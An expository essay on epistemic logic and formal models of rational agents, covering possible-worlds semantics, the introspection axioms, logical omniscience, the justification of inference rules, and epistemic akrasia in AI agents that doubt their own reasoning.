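# Valid inference and self-knowledge in formal models of rational agents

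## Describing a reasoner with a logic of knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic provides a notation for what an agent knows and believes, including what it knows and believes about its own knowledge and beliefs. The agent can be a person, a robot, a program or a player in a game. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires. Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of epistemic logic in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it the form it still mostly has. Computer scientists and economists later used it to analyse distributed systems, security protocols and games, and the same tools are also used in theoretical work on advanced AI.

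Most of these models assume that the agent draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Most also assume that the agent can tell what it knows and what it doesn't. No physical reasoner meets the first assumption. It is much less clear whether such a reasoner can still meet the second, and stating that question precisely requires some formal tools.

### Ruling out alternatives

Hintikka's idea is that knowing something means having information that rules out every alternative to it. Take all the ways things might be, and divide them into those compatible with the agent's information and those that the information excludes. The agent knows p if p is true in every compatible one. (Logicians call these alternatives "possible worlds". Hintikka disliked the term because, according to *Beyond knowing that* (2016), his own models may contain only situations, which describe a world in part.)

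An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) shows how this works. Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q be "there is a dog in the yard". The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog. The clucking rules out every world without a hen, so two worlds remain:

- w1: hen and dog
- w2: hen, no dog (the actual world)

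K stands for "the agent knows that". Kp is true at w2, since p holds in both worlds. Kq is false, since q fails at w2. Zoe doesn't know that the dog is absent either, because at w1 it is present.

Zoe also knows that she knows about the hen. By the same definition, KKp is true at w2 if Kp is true at both worlds. Kp is true at both because, if w1 were the actual world, Zoe would hear the same clucking and would again be left with w1 and w2. For the same reason, ¬Kq ("Zoe does not know q") holds at both worlds, so she knows that she doesn't know whether the dog is there.

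This calculation treats what Zoe would know at w1 as a fact about w1, just like the hen. A three-world model in Fagin and colleagues shows this more clearly. It is sunny in San Francisco in worlds s and u, but not in t. Agent 1 cannot tell s from t, and agent 2 cannot tell s from u. Although s and u have the same weather, they are different worlds because in u agent 1 knows that it is sunny, and in s agent 1 does not. In s, agent 2 knows that it is sunny but does not know whether agent 1 knows.

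The general definition needs only a set of worlds, a record of which basic sentences are true at each, and arrows between worlds. An arrow from w to v means that at w the agent considers v possible. Logicians call the arrows the accessibility relation and the whole structure a Kripke model, after Saul Kripke. For any sentence φ, Kφ is true at w when φ is true at every world that an arrow from w reaches. Belief works the same way, with its own set of arrows and the operator B for "the agent believes that".

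Zoe's self-knowledge came from the pattern of her arrows, and not every pattern produces it. Suppose an agent reads a thermometer by eye and can be off by one degree. Consider three worlds, at 20, 21 and 22 degrees, with arrows from each world to itself and to its neighbours, and let p be "it is below 22 degrees". At 20 the agent considers only 20 and 21 possible, so it knows p. At 21 it also considers 22 possible, so it does not know p. Since the agent at 20 cannot rule out 21, it knows p but does not know that it knows p. This is roughly the case that the philosopher Timothy Williamson uses to argue against the principle that knowing implies knowing that one knows. It also shows that self-knowledge in these models depends on the pattern of arrows, since nothing in them represents an agent examining its own mind.

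### The axioms and the logics built from them

One can write down the principles that K or B should obey instead of drawing arrows. Here φ and ψ stand for any sentences, → means "if ... then", ∧ means "and", and ⊥ is a contradiction such as p ∧ ¬p.

| Principle | In symbols | In words | What the arrows must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | If the agent knows an implication and its antecedent, it knows the consequent | Nothing |
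| Necessitation (a rule) | From the theorem φ, infer Kφ | The agent knows every theorem of the logic | Nothing |
| Factivity | Kφ → φ | What the agent knows is true | Every world has an arrow to itself |
| Consistency | ¬B⊥ | The agent does not believe a contradiction | Every world has an arrow to some world |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it | If w leads to v and v leads to u, then w leads to u |
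| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it | If w leads to both v and u, then v leads to u |

Distribution, necessitation and both kinds of introspection have versions for belief, with B in place of K. Many textbooks call distribution "axiom K", which is easy to confuse with the operator K.

Distribution and necessitation both follow from the possible-worlds definition of knowledge, so neither can be dropped while keeping that definition. If φ → ψ and φ are both true at every world the agent considers possible, then ψ is true at all of them too, no matter which worlds those are. A sentence that is true at every world of every model is also true at the worlds the agent considers possible, so the agent knows it. Necessitation applies only to theorems and does not license the step from "φ is true" to "the agent knows φ". For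 example, there is no dog in Zoe's yard, but she does not know that.

van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, set out the standard combinations. All of them contain the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, distribution, necessitation, and modus ponens (the rule that takes φ and φ → ψ to ψ). Then:

- S4 adds factivity and positive introspection.
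- S5 adds negative introspection to S4. (Positive introspection is then redundant, since the other axioms of S5 imply it.)
- KD45 is the usual logic of belief. It has consistency in place of factivity, and both kinds of introspection.

For a single agent, S5 and KD45 can be modelled more simply than with arrows between worlds. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* uses one fixed set of worlds that the agent considers possible, whichever world is actual. For KD45, the set must have at least one member but may exclude the actual world, so the agent can believe something false. For S5, the set contains every world in the model, so the agent cannot be wrong. Both kinds of introspection hold because whether the agent believes φ depends only on the fixed set, and so is the same at every world, including those the agent considers possible.

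Logicians disagree about whether knowledge behaves like S5. Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection. He argued that what an agent knows now is compatible with a situation in which it has learned more. But the present situation is not an alternative from that better-informed one, because the agent knows less in the present situation. So some arrows run only one way, whereas factivity and negative introspection together require every arrow to run both ways. Fagin and colleagues still use S5 for knowledge, and KD45 for belief. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call all of these axioms idealisations and negative introspection the most debatable.

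Problems also arise when one agent has both a knowledge operator and a belief operator. Suppose knowledge obeys negative introspection, beliefs are consistent, and the agent believes whatever it knows. If the agent does not know a sentence φ, then it knows that it does not know φ, and so it believes that it does not know φ. Because its beliefs are consistent, it cannot also believe that it knows φ. So whenever the agent believes that it knows something, it does know it. If we add the seemingly harmless principle that to believe something is to believe that one knows it, every belief counts as knowledge. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann stated this result in 1986, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving up any one of the four assumptions is enough to avoid it. I take this as a reason to add assumptions about self-knowledge one at a time.

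### Proofs, and sentences of arithmetic about proofs

An inference is valid when its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true. That definition concerns truth. A proof is something more mechanical: a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. A theorem is the last line of some proof. Here is a short proof, from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, that an agent who knows "φ and ψ" knows φ:

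1. (φ ∧ ψ) → φ (a tautology)
2. K((φ ∧ ψ) → φ) (necessitation, from line 1)
3. K((φ ∧ ψ) → φ) → (K(φ ∧ ψ) → Kφ) (distribution)
4. K(φ ∧ ψ) → Kφ (modus ponens, from lines 2 and 3)

In each of the logics above, such as S5, the theorems are exactly the sentences true at every world of every model whose arrows meet that logic's conditions.

A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. Its theorems are closed under the rules of proof, so anything the rules yield from theorems is also a theorem. We can therefore describe an ideal reasoner without using worlds, as one that believes exactly what a given theory proves. We can ask whether this reasoner knows its own beliefs only if the theory can express "the theory proves φ".

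Arithmetic has a provability predicate, thanks to a coding that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The coding gives each symbol a number, so a sentence, which is a finite string of symbols, becomes a string of numbers. One can pack that string into a single number. For example, the string 3, 1, 4 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴, or 15,000, and factoring recovers the string. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it gets a number as well. Checking a proof is mechanical, so on the coded numbers it becomes a calculation, which a formula using only addition, multiplication and logic can describe. This formula means "x is the number of a proof of the sentence with number y". Adding "there is an x such that" in front of it gives the provability predicate, Prov(y), which is true of exactly the numbers of provable sentences. The same method works for programs. A program is a finite text, and a finished run is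 a finite list of machine states, each determined by the one before, so "this program halts on this input" also becomes a statement about whole numbers.

Prov resembles the operator B, but it applies to the number that encodes a sentence rather than to the sentence itself. Sentences of arithmetic can describe numbers, including their own code numbers, so a sentence can mean that it is itself provable, or that it is not. This self-reference leads to Löb's theorem, which strictly limits a theory's ability to prove that whatever it proves is true.

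### Agents that have not finished thinking

This description of a reasoner leaves out the effort that reasoning takes. A bounded agent has limited time or memory, or can take only a limited number of inference steps. Security researchers routinely rely on such limits. Halpern and Pucella, for example, describe an adversary who cannot factor a large composite number, even though the number determines its factors.

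In a possible-worlds model, an agent that accepts "p or q" and "not p or q" immediately knows q. Of the four combinations of truth values for p and q, the first sentence eliminates the one where both are false, the second eliminates the one where p is true and q is false, and q is true in the two that remain. But a program may store both sentences without yet having considered the cases where p is true and where p is false. Then q is not in its memory, and nothing it does will depend on q. Hintikka wrote in 1962 that one cannot infer that someone knows q merely because q follows from something they know, since they may fail to see that it follows. An agent that never fails in this way is called logically omniscient.

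A second example is an agent's uncertainty about a distant digit of pi. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, which a computer can check quickly but a person with a pencil cannot. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) uses the 10^100th digit, which is too distant to compute by brute force. The definition of pi fixes every digit, so each is the same in all possible worlds. Still, an agent that has not done the calculation might reasonably give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth.

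This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic and the agent's information already settle but that the agent has not worked out. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) describes it as uncertainty about sentences whose truth-values nobody has calculated. Zoe's uncertainty about the dog is ordinary, and she has to look over the fence to resolve it. *Logical Induction* (2016) points out that an agent with a question like the one about pi can become less uncertain just by thinking longer. Even complete information about the physical world would not help, because an agent can be certain which mathematical description fits its universe and still be unsure of most of what that description implies (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

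Suppose the agent that stored "p or q" and "not p or q" is asked whether it believes q. If its beliefs are the sentences in its memory, the right answer is no, and the agent can find that answer by searching its memory, though it stops being right as soon as the agent derives q. If its beliefs include everything that follows from those sentences, the right answer is yes, but the agent has to derive q before it can say so. The digit of pi raises a similar problem, since an agent that has not finished calculating the digit may not have finished calculating its own probability for it either. Halpern and Pucella review four ways to represent an agent that misses conclusions, and in the general version of each, both introspection axioms fail along with omniscience. Particular bounded agents could still satisfy those axioms, so it remains an open question whether an agent that has not drawn all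 its conclusions can know what it believes.

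## What an inference rule claims about the agent

Modus ponens, the rule that takes φ and φ → ψ to ψ, can enter a model of an agent in several ways. A theorist may use it to work out facts about the agent. The agent's beliefs may be closed under it, so that they include ψ whenever they include φ and φ → ψ. Or the agent may believe that the rule never leads from true sentences to a false one. People describe all three by saying that the agent reasons validly, but a theorist can apply the rule to an agent whose beliefs are not closed under it, and an agent's beliefs can be closed under it even if the agent has no beliefs about the rule.

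### Using a rule, obeying it and believing in it

Suppose a robot's memory contains "the battery is low" and "if the battery is low, the robot must recharge". An engineer knows that a red light comes on whenever "the battery is low" is in memory, so she concludes by modus ponens that the light is on. Whether the robot itself has concluded that it must recharge depends on what its program does with the two sentences.

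Halpern and Pucella study logics in which an agent's knowledge can be any finite list of sentences, so it may include p and p → q but lack q. They show that the theorist can prove everything that holds of all such agents using only the tautologies of propositional logic and modus ponens. The theorist treats Kp as an unanalysed statement, like "the red light is on". Modus ponens gives r from Kp and Kp → r, but it does not give Kq from Kp and K(p → q), because K(p → q) is not a conditional with Kp as its antecedent. Deriving Kq requires the distribution axiom, which states that the agent's knowledge is closed under modus ponens.

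An agent can come close to closure without reaching it. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) describes a model in which an agent keeps its information in separate pieces. The agent believes every consequence of each piece but cannot combine the pieces, so if p is one piece and p → q is another, it does not believe q.

Suppose the robot now has a procedure that searches its memory for pairs of the form φ and φ → ψ, adds ψ, and repeats until it finds nothing new. Its beliefs are then closed under modus ponens, but they are all about batteries and recharging. The belief that modus ponens preserves truth is about sentences in general, so a robot whose language has only sentences like "the battery is low" cannot express it. A logically omniscient agent believes every tautology of the form (φ ∧ (φ → ψ)) → ψ, but each one concerns a particular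 φ and ψ. An agent could believe all of them without having the general belief that every such inference preserves truth.

Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, draws the same distinction for people. On his account, someone reasons according to modus ponens if, whenever they believe p and "if p, then q", they are disposed either to believe q or to reject one of the premises. Believing that the rule preserves truth is a different kind of state. The option of rejecting a premise also means that reasoning can remove beliefs as well as add them, whereas closure only describes the beliefs an agent has at one moment. For example, a commuter may believe that today is a weekday, and that if today is a weekday the 8:15 train will run. When she learns that the train is not running, she may realise that today is a public holiday and give up one of these beliefs.

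Believing that a rule is valid does not make an agent's beliefs closed under it. A logician can be certain that modus ponens preserves truth and still fail to draw the conclusion that follows from two facts she learned in different years.

### Deriving omniscience

On its own, the distribution axiom attributes very little, since an agent that knows nothing satisfies it. Logical omniscience comes from combining it with necessitation. Suppose ψ follows logically from φ₁ and φ₂. Then φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ) is a theorem, and the proof runs as follows:

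1. φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ) (theorem)
2. K(φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ)) (necessitation, from line 1)
3. Kφ₁ → K(φ₂ → ψ) (distribution and modus ponens, from line 2)
4. K(φ₂ → ψ) → (Kφ₂ → Kψ) (distribution)
5. Kφ₁ → (Kφ₂ → Kψ) (propositional logic, from lines 3 and 4)

So an agent that knows φ₁ and φ₂ knows ψ. Each further premise takes one more use of distribution, and since every proof has finitely many premises, the agent knows everything that its knowledge implies. Logical truths need no premises, so the agent knows them by necessitation alone.

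The length of the proof of line 1 makes no difference. Suppose an agent reads the number 8051 on a card. It is a theorem of arithmetic that if the number on the card is 8051, then its prime factors are 83 and 97. If the logic includes the theorems of arithmetic, necessitation gives the agent knowledge of this conditional, and distribution then gives it knowledge of the factors. The derivation is the same for a 600-digit product of two large primes, although no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer factor it in a practical amount of time. Leaving arithmetic out of the logic doesn't avoid the problem, because multiplying binary numbers of a fixed length takes only "and", "or" and "not" operations on their digits, so one can write the same conditional as a very long tautology of propositional logic.

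The same difficulty arises with much smaller numbers. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, observe that someone can know that 113 guests came to a ball without knowing that the number of guests was prime. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out that anyone who knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, would know all its theorems. If those axioms imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, everyone who has learned the axioms would already know that the conjecture is true.

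### What necessitation does to an axiom

Necessitation is easy to misuse in a proof because it applies only to theorems. Someone might assume φ, apply the rule to get Kφ, and conclude that φ → Kφ. If that held for every sentence, including negations, the agent would know whether any given sentence was true. Adding factivity would then make Kφ equivalent to φ, so the operator would be useless.

Necessitation applies only to theorems, but every axiom is a theorem, so the agent knows every axiom the theorist adds. For example, the theorist may have meant factivity, Kφ → φ, only as an outside description of the agent, saying that what it knows is true. Necessitation turns it into K(Kφ → φ), so the agent knows this about itself. Applying the rule again gives K(K(Kφ → φ)), and so on without end. In a logic with two agents and a necessitation rule for each, agent 1 also knows that whatever agent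 2 knows is true.

This may seem harmless for knowledge, since only truths can be known. For belief, the corresponding axiom Bφ → φ attributes much more to the agent. Suppose a robot may have a fault that makes it certain that a door is locked. In the actual world, w, the robot has no fault and the door is locked. In another world, v, it has the fault and the door is open. At w, the robot considers both worlds possible, and at v, it considers only w possible. Everything the robot believes at w is true, because w is among the worlds it considers possible there. But the sentence "if the robot believes that the door is locked, then it is locked" is false at v. Since the robot at w cannot rule out v, it does not believe that sentence.

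So the robot's beliefs are all true, but the robot does not believe that they are. A theorist who adopts the truth of the robot's beliefs as an axiom excludes the model, because an axiom has to hold at every world, including v. The theorist thereby attributes to the robot a belief in its own reliability, a form of self-trust that causes serious trouble for agents that rely on proofs.

We can avoid this by stating the robot's good record as a premise about w, since necessitation does not apply to such a premise, or by dropping necessitation. Halpern and Pucella consider a system whose only principles are the tautologies, modus ponens and factivity. An agent that knows nothing satisfies all three, so in that system factivity does not imply that the agent knows anything about itself.

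### Defences of the idealisation

Nobody who uses these logics thinks that people or computers are omniscient, and some users interpret K in a way that makes omniscience harmless. Hintikka suggested in 1962 that K could stand for what follows from an agent's knowledge, although Klassen and colleagues note that he did not favour this reading. Under this reading, the agent with the card "knows" the factors of 8051 only in the sense that the digits determine them. Hector Levesque later called what follows from an agent's beliefs "implicit belief", and proposed a different logic for the explicit beliefs that the agent really has.

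On a slightly stronger reading, K covers whatever the agent could come to know by reasoning from what it already knows. Hawke and colleagues give a counterexample. Beth knows Theorem 1 because her tutor, whom she rightly trusts, has told her it is true. Her professor, who is rarely wrong, has told her that Theorem 2 is true, but this time he is mistaken. After a lot of work, Beth proves that the two theorems are inconsistent. It follows from what she knows that Theorem 2 is false. But she reasonably concludes that her tutor might be the one who is wrong, and she stops believing Theorem 1. Her correct reasoning has led her to lose her knowledge of Theorem 1, and she never learns that Theorem 2 is false.

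A defender can go back to the weaker reading, since the falsity of Theorem 2 did follow from what Beth knew. But on that reading, K describes a relation between sentences and no longer implies that the agent could reach the conclusion. Hawke and colleagues also think that some closure is not an idealisation. Nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that he is late, however badly they reason, because his being late is part of what they know.

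The logic can also serve as a norm, describing how an ideal reasoner's beliefs would fit together. On this view, the rest of us fall short of it. That is plausible for someone who believes p and p → q but denies q when asked, and less plausible for someone who has never thought about q. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or 6 is prime" and infinitely many other useless sentences, and an agent with limited memory does better without them. Epistemologists also disagree about whether even an ideal agent would know every consequence of what it knows. I know that I have hands, which implies that I am not a bodiless brain receiving false sensations, but it is not obvious that I know I am not such a brain.

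Robert Stalnaker's objection, which Klassen and colleagues quote, applies to both defences. He wrote in 1991 that computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". A computation produces something that the agent's information implies, so an agent that already has everything its information implies gains nothing by computing. A theory of reasoning that assumes omniscience therefore leaves out reasoning itself, whereas a physicist who ignores friction leaves out only a small force that can be added back later. Parikh connects this with an older puzzle about how anyone can learn from a deduction when the conclusion is already implicit in the premises. According to Parikh, Socrates' answer in Plato's *Meno* suggests that we learn nothing.

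The idea that an agent already has the information is still partly right. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is divisible by 3. She already knew every step. Likewise, a weak chess player who allows checkmate in two moves knew that the opponent's bishop could go to the fatal square and what could happen next. Schwarz thinks that both lacked access to the information in a usable form.

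This supports Hintikka's alternative reading of K and makes Stalnaker's objection more serious. A strong and a weak player looking at the same board have the same information about the position, so a logic that describes only this information cannot distinguish them. Schwarz is also dissatisfied with models that divide an agent's information into separate fragments, because people can typically combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. He thinks a better model would describe how agents store and retrieve information, but is unsure whether a simple, general one exists.

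### What entitles a reasoner to its rules

An agent that is not omniscient has to draw its conclusions one at a time, using some rule. It might seem that the agent could use a rule because it believes that the rule is valid. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, raised a famous difficulty for this idea in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two sentences:

- (A) Any two lengths that both match a third length also match one another.
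- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both match a third length.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept (Z), that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise says that he does not yet accept the conditional (C), "if A and B are true, Z must be true". He accepts C when Achilles asks him to, but he still doesn't accept Z, because he has not granted (D), "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true". He then accepts D and asks for the next conditional. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down over a thousand of them.

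The same thing would happen to a robot that could store sentences but had no procedure for deriving new ones. Adding "from φ and φ → ψ, one may infer ψ" to its memory would not let it derive anything. At least one rule therefore has to be part of how the reasoner works, but not every rule does. A program that applies modus ponens can derive p from not-not-p if it stores the conditional "if not-not-p, then p". The logics of knowledge above work this way, with many axioms and only two rules. So Carroll's regress affects only a reasoner's basic rules, and the reply to it is that Achilles should never have agreed to treat such a rule as a premise.

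The philosopher Saul Kripke asked in lectures in the 1970s whether a person could adopt a basic rule of inference by deciding to accept it. Romina Padró later developed his argument under the name "the adoption problem". Someone who never goes from a general statement to its instances might accept that all ravens are black and that there is a raven behind the shed, but draw no conclusion about its colour. Suppose we tell him that every general statement implies each of its instances, and he believes us. What we told him is itself a general statement, so to apply it to the statement about ravens, he would have to go from a general statement to an instance, which he doesn't do. If he could do that, he would not need our advice. Kripke was arguing against the view that we can choose a logic in the way we choose a scientific theory.

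A reasoner who lacks a basic rule can still acquire it by means other than accepting a principle. Children may acquire rules by imitation and practice, and an engineer can install modus ponens in a robot by writing a few lines of code. These cases are consistent with Kripke's main point, because neither the child nor the robot begins to use the rule as a result of judging it to be valid.

In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian and Williamson disagree about what entitles reasoners to use their basic rules if they don't choose them. The simplest answer, which Boghossian considers first and finds far too generous, is that an inference of a valid kind from justified premises always gives a justified conclusion. Suppose someone notes that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, with n greater than 2, and immediately infers that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. The inference never leads from truth to falsehood,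 because this is Fermat's last theorem, but a person who knows nothing of Andrew Wiles's proof has no right to draw the conclusion.

Boghossian argues that the obvious repair, requiring that the reasoner be able to know by reflection alone that the premises support the conclusion, leads back to Carroll's regress. Suppose I know that every inference by modus ponens is valid and want to use this to justify a particular one. I have to reason that all inferences of this form are valid, that this inference has the form, and so that this inference is valid. Boghossian counts that step as a use of modus ponens, so I must already be entitled to the rule. He concludes that basic inferences are "blind but blameless", meaning that the reasoner is justified in making them without being able to say why. To explain how this is possible, he suggests that being disposed to infer by modus ponens is part of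 having the concept "if", so nobody could understand "if" first and only later become entitled to use the rule.

Williamson rejects that account of what it takes to have a concept. Some people seem to be counterexamples to it. The logician Vann McGee has argued that modus ponens fails for some sentences with one "if" inside another, and he plainly understands the word "if". Florian Demont objects instead that being entitled to infer by a rule is worthless unless one can also be justified in claiming that the inference is valid.

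Boghossian does think we can be justified in claiming this, by an argument that uses the rule itself. By the truth table for "if", if p is true and "if p, then q" is true, then q is true. Suppose that p and "if p, then q" are both true. Then q must be true. The last step is an instance of modus ponens, which makes the argument rule-circular. Many philosophers hold that such arguments justify nothing. Boghossian answers that a ban on them would rule out every justification of logic, including an empirical one. W. V. Quine proposed that we test a logic together with the rest of science and keep the combination that best predicts our observations. But we would need modus ponens or something like it to work out which combination that is.

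Boghossian then adds the principle that we can be entitled to reason by a rule only if it is possible to be justified in believing that the rule preserves truth. Together with the ban, this implies that nobody is entitled to use modus ponens, and so that no conclusion reached by deduction is justified, including the conclusion that modus ponens is unjustified. He takes this to be a good reason to doubt the ban.

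As *Knowledge of Validity* explains, defenders of rule-circular arguments offer them to people who already reason with a rule, such as modus ponens, and want to know whether they may believe that it is valid. They do not expect to persuade a sceptic who refuses to use the rule. Even for people who do use it, a worry remains, because a reasoner that checks its own rules by using them will sometimes approve bad ones. For example, someone who infers that a sentence is true whenever it appears in a certain book can infer that the book is reliable, provided the book contains a sentence to that effect.

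Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, find it unsatisfactory to defend modus ponens by saying that justification has to stop somewhere and that modus ponens is a good place. They agree that nobody could have a non-circular justification for every rule that features in their own justifications. But someone who routinely inferred p from q and "if p, then q", which is a fallacy, could defend that rule in the same way.

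### Doubting one's own reasoning

An agent can apply its rules correctly and then receive evidence that it has not. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes an AI agent that examines the source code of a software library and soundly infers that an attacker could exploit one of the library's functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator finds no particular error, and the warning is mistaken on this occasion, but the agent cannot know this. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning, but the agent continues to believe its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one is not justified in believing it.

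The introspection axioms do not rule out akrasia. In KD45, an agent that believes p also believes that it believes p, and since its beliefs are consistent, it cannot believe that it does not believe p. Agolli's agent can be right about what it believes and still be akratic, because its mistake can be about how well it reasoned.

Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent should drop its conclusion. Some hold that it should, because the warning removes the justification that the source code provided, even though the inference was sound. Michael Titelbaum holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so the agent should give up its self-assessment instead. Others say that the agent may keep both beliefs, because the source code still supports one and the warning supports the other. The last view risks letting the agent combine the two beliefs and infer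 that its evidence is misleading this time. It could then dismiss every warning by appeal to the conclusions that the warnings put in doubt.

A more practical argument for dropping the conclusion, which Agolli adapts from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, avoids this dispute. If the agent cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, it can only adopt a general policy. Suppose 1,000 of its conclusions receive a warning, 900 from defective reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. Keeping a conclusion from sound reasoning scores 1, keeping one from defective reasoning scores −1, and dropping either kind scores 0. Keeping everything scores −800, and dropping everything scores 0. An agent with no other information should therefore drop the conclusion, even though in the software case this means losing a good one.

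Agolli's reply is that some agents may have more to go on. Suppose the process that decides which conclusions to keep responds to an internal signal that the self-assessment cannot consult. The signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and in 45 of the 900 defective ones. Keeping a conclusion only when the signal is present scores 95 − 45 = 50, which is better than dropping everything. The self-assessment has its own source of information, a fallible check of the inference, and it approves a conclusion when the check is favourable. Agolli distributes the cases as follows:

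| Internal signal | Fallible check | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 defective ones. Yet the agent's score would fall from 50 to 37 if it had to drop every conclusion the self-assessment rejected. This veto would change what the agent does only in the 101 cases where the signal is present and the self-assessment rejects the conclusion, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. Most of its correct assessments are rejections of the 836 defective conclusions that the agent would have dropped anyway.

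The self-assessment's doubts are still useful to this agent. Suppose that it also reports the conclusions it keeps, with the same scoring, and that for 0.2 points it can fully verify a conclusion first, which stops it from reporting a defective one. For the 101 disputed conclusions, reporting without verification scores 57 − 44 = 13, and verifying first scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 that the self-assessment approves, verification would lose more points than it saved. So the agent does best by keeping the disputed conclusions, continuing to doubt them, and verifying them before it reports them. If the self-assessment could also use the signal, it would approve the 101 conclusions and the akrasia would disappear.

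An agent can also be akratic because it is ignoring a real mistake. Agolli's example is an auditing agent that decides an invoice was paid twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The agent's self-assessment is correctly negative, but it keeps the conclusion when it should drop it. The conflict between belief and self-assessment is the same as in the software case, so the conflict alone doesn't show which one is wrong. For the same reason, training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree may improve its reasoning, or may only teach it to approve every conclusion. Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should always prompt scrutiny of a conclusion, but should force the agent to drop it only where there is evidence that doing so improves the agent's ability to tell sound from defective reasoning.

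With nine defective cases for every sound one, the agent should act on the signal, rather than drop every conclusion that received a warning, only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to be present in a sound case as in a defective one. In the example it is 19 times as likely. If it were present in 108 of the defective cases instead of 45, the agent would score 95 − 108 = −13 and would do better to drop all those conclusions. Agolli cites studies in which language models contain information about their own errors that they do not report. But those studies measure whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning, or shown that such a signal guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning while being unavailable to its self-assessment.

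## Introspection and what it requires of a computing agent

S5 and KD45 assume that an agent is never wrong about what it believes. How demanding this assumption is depends on what we mean by "believes". Even a float switch satisfies it under one common meaning, while no consistent computer program that knows arithmetic can satisfy it under another. Positive and negative introspection also need separate treatment, because an agent that has reached a conclusion can point to the steps that led to it, but an agent that has not reached one may have to establish that it never will.

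### Knowledge that an observer ascribes

In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi describe a system as the set of all its possible histories. At every moment, each component has a local state containing all the information available to it. A component knows φ if φ is true whenever the component has its current local state, in any history.

The water in a tank may be 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres deep, and a float switch closes when the depth is at least 3 metres. The switch counts as knowing whatever is true at every depth where it would be in the same state. Suppose the depth is 3 metres. The switch is closed, as it would be at 4 metres, so it knows that the water is at least 3 metres deep. It also knows that it knows this, because it would know the same thing at 4 metres. It does not know that the depth is 4 metres, because the depth could be 3. It knows that it doesn't know this, because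 it would not know it at 4 metres either.

The same reasoning works for any component. Situations in which the component has the same local state form a group, and whether it knows φ depends only on the group, so both kinds of introspection hold. Factivity holds too, because the actual situation is in its own group, and the resulting logic is S5.

The switch has only two positions and has computed none of this; the observer does all the reasoning. As in any possible-worlds model, the switch also counts as knowing every logical truth. Halpern and colleagues accept this because the system's designer ascribes the knowledge, and nobody assumes that a component can answer questions about what it knows. Such ascriptions are still useful. If a pump must not start unless the water is at least 3 metres deep, a designer can ask whether the switch's state carries enough information to enforce that rule.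 But an agent that must act on its knowledge, including its knowledge of itself, must be able to compute that knowledge.

### When belief means provability

Suppose that an agent believes exactly the theorems of a theory T, so that Bφ means Prov(φ), "T proves φ". T is consistent and contains Peano arithmetic, and it can also contain facts about doors and batteries. It is computably enumerable, which means that some program can list its theorems, and therefore the agent's beliefs, one after another. The agent is still idealised, since it believes every consequence of its axioms, however long each takes to derive.

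This agent has positive introspection, meaning that whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. If T proves φ, some number encodes the proof, and T can carry out the calculation that checks this. So T proves that this number encodes a proof of φ, and therefore proves Prov(φ), the statement that some number does.

One can carry out this argument inside Peano arithmetic, so T also proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)) for every φ. The agent therefore believes, sentence by sentence, that it has positive introspection. Schwarz points out that the usual proof requires the belief predicate to have the form "there is a number that passes a certain mechanical check". If no program could list the agent's beliefs, the predicate might not have this form, and the proof would need a further assumption. Schwarz thinks positive introspection itself would be enough.

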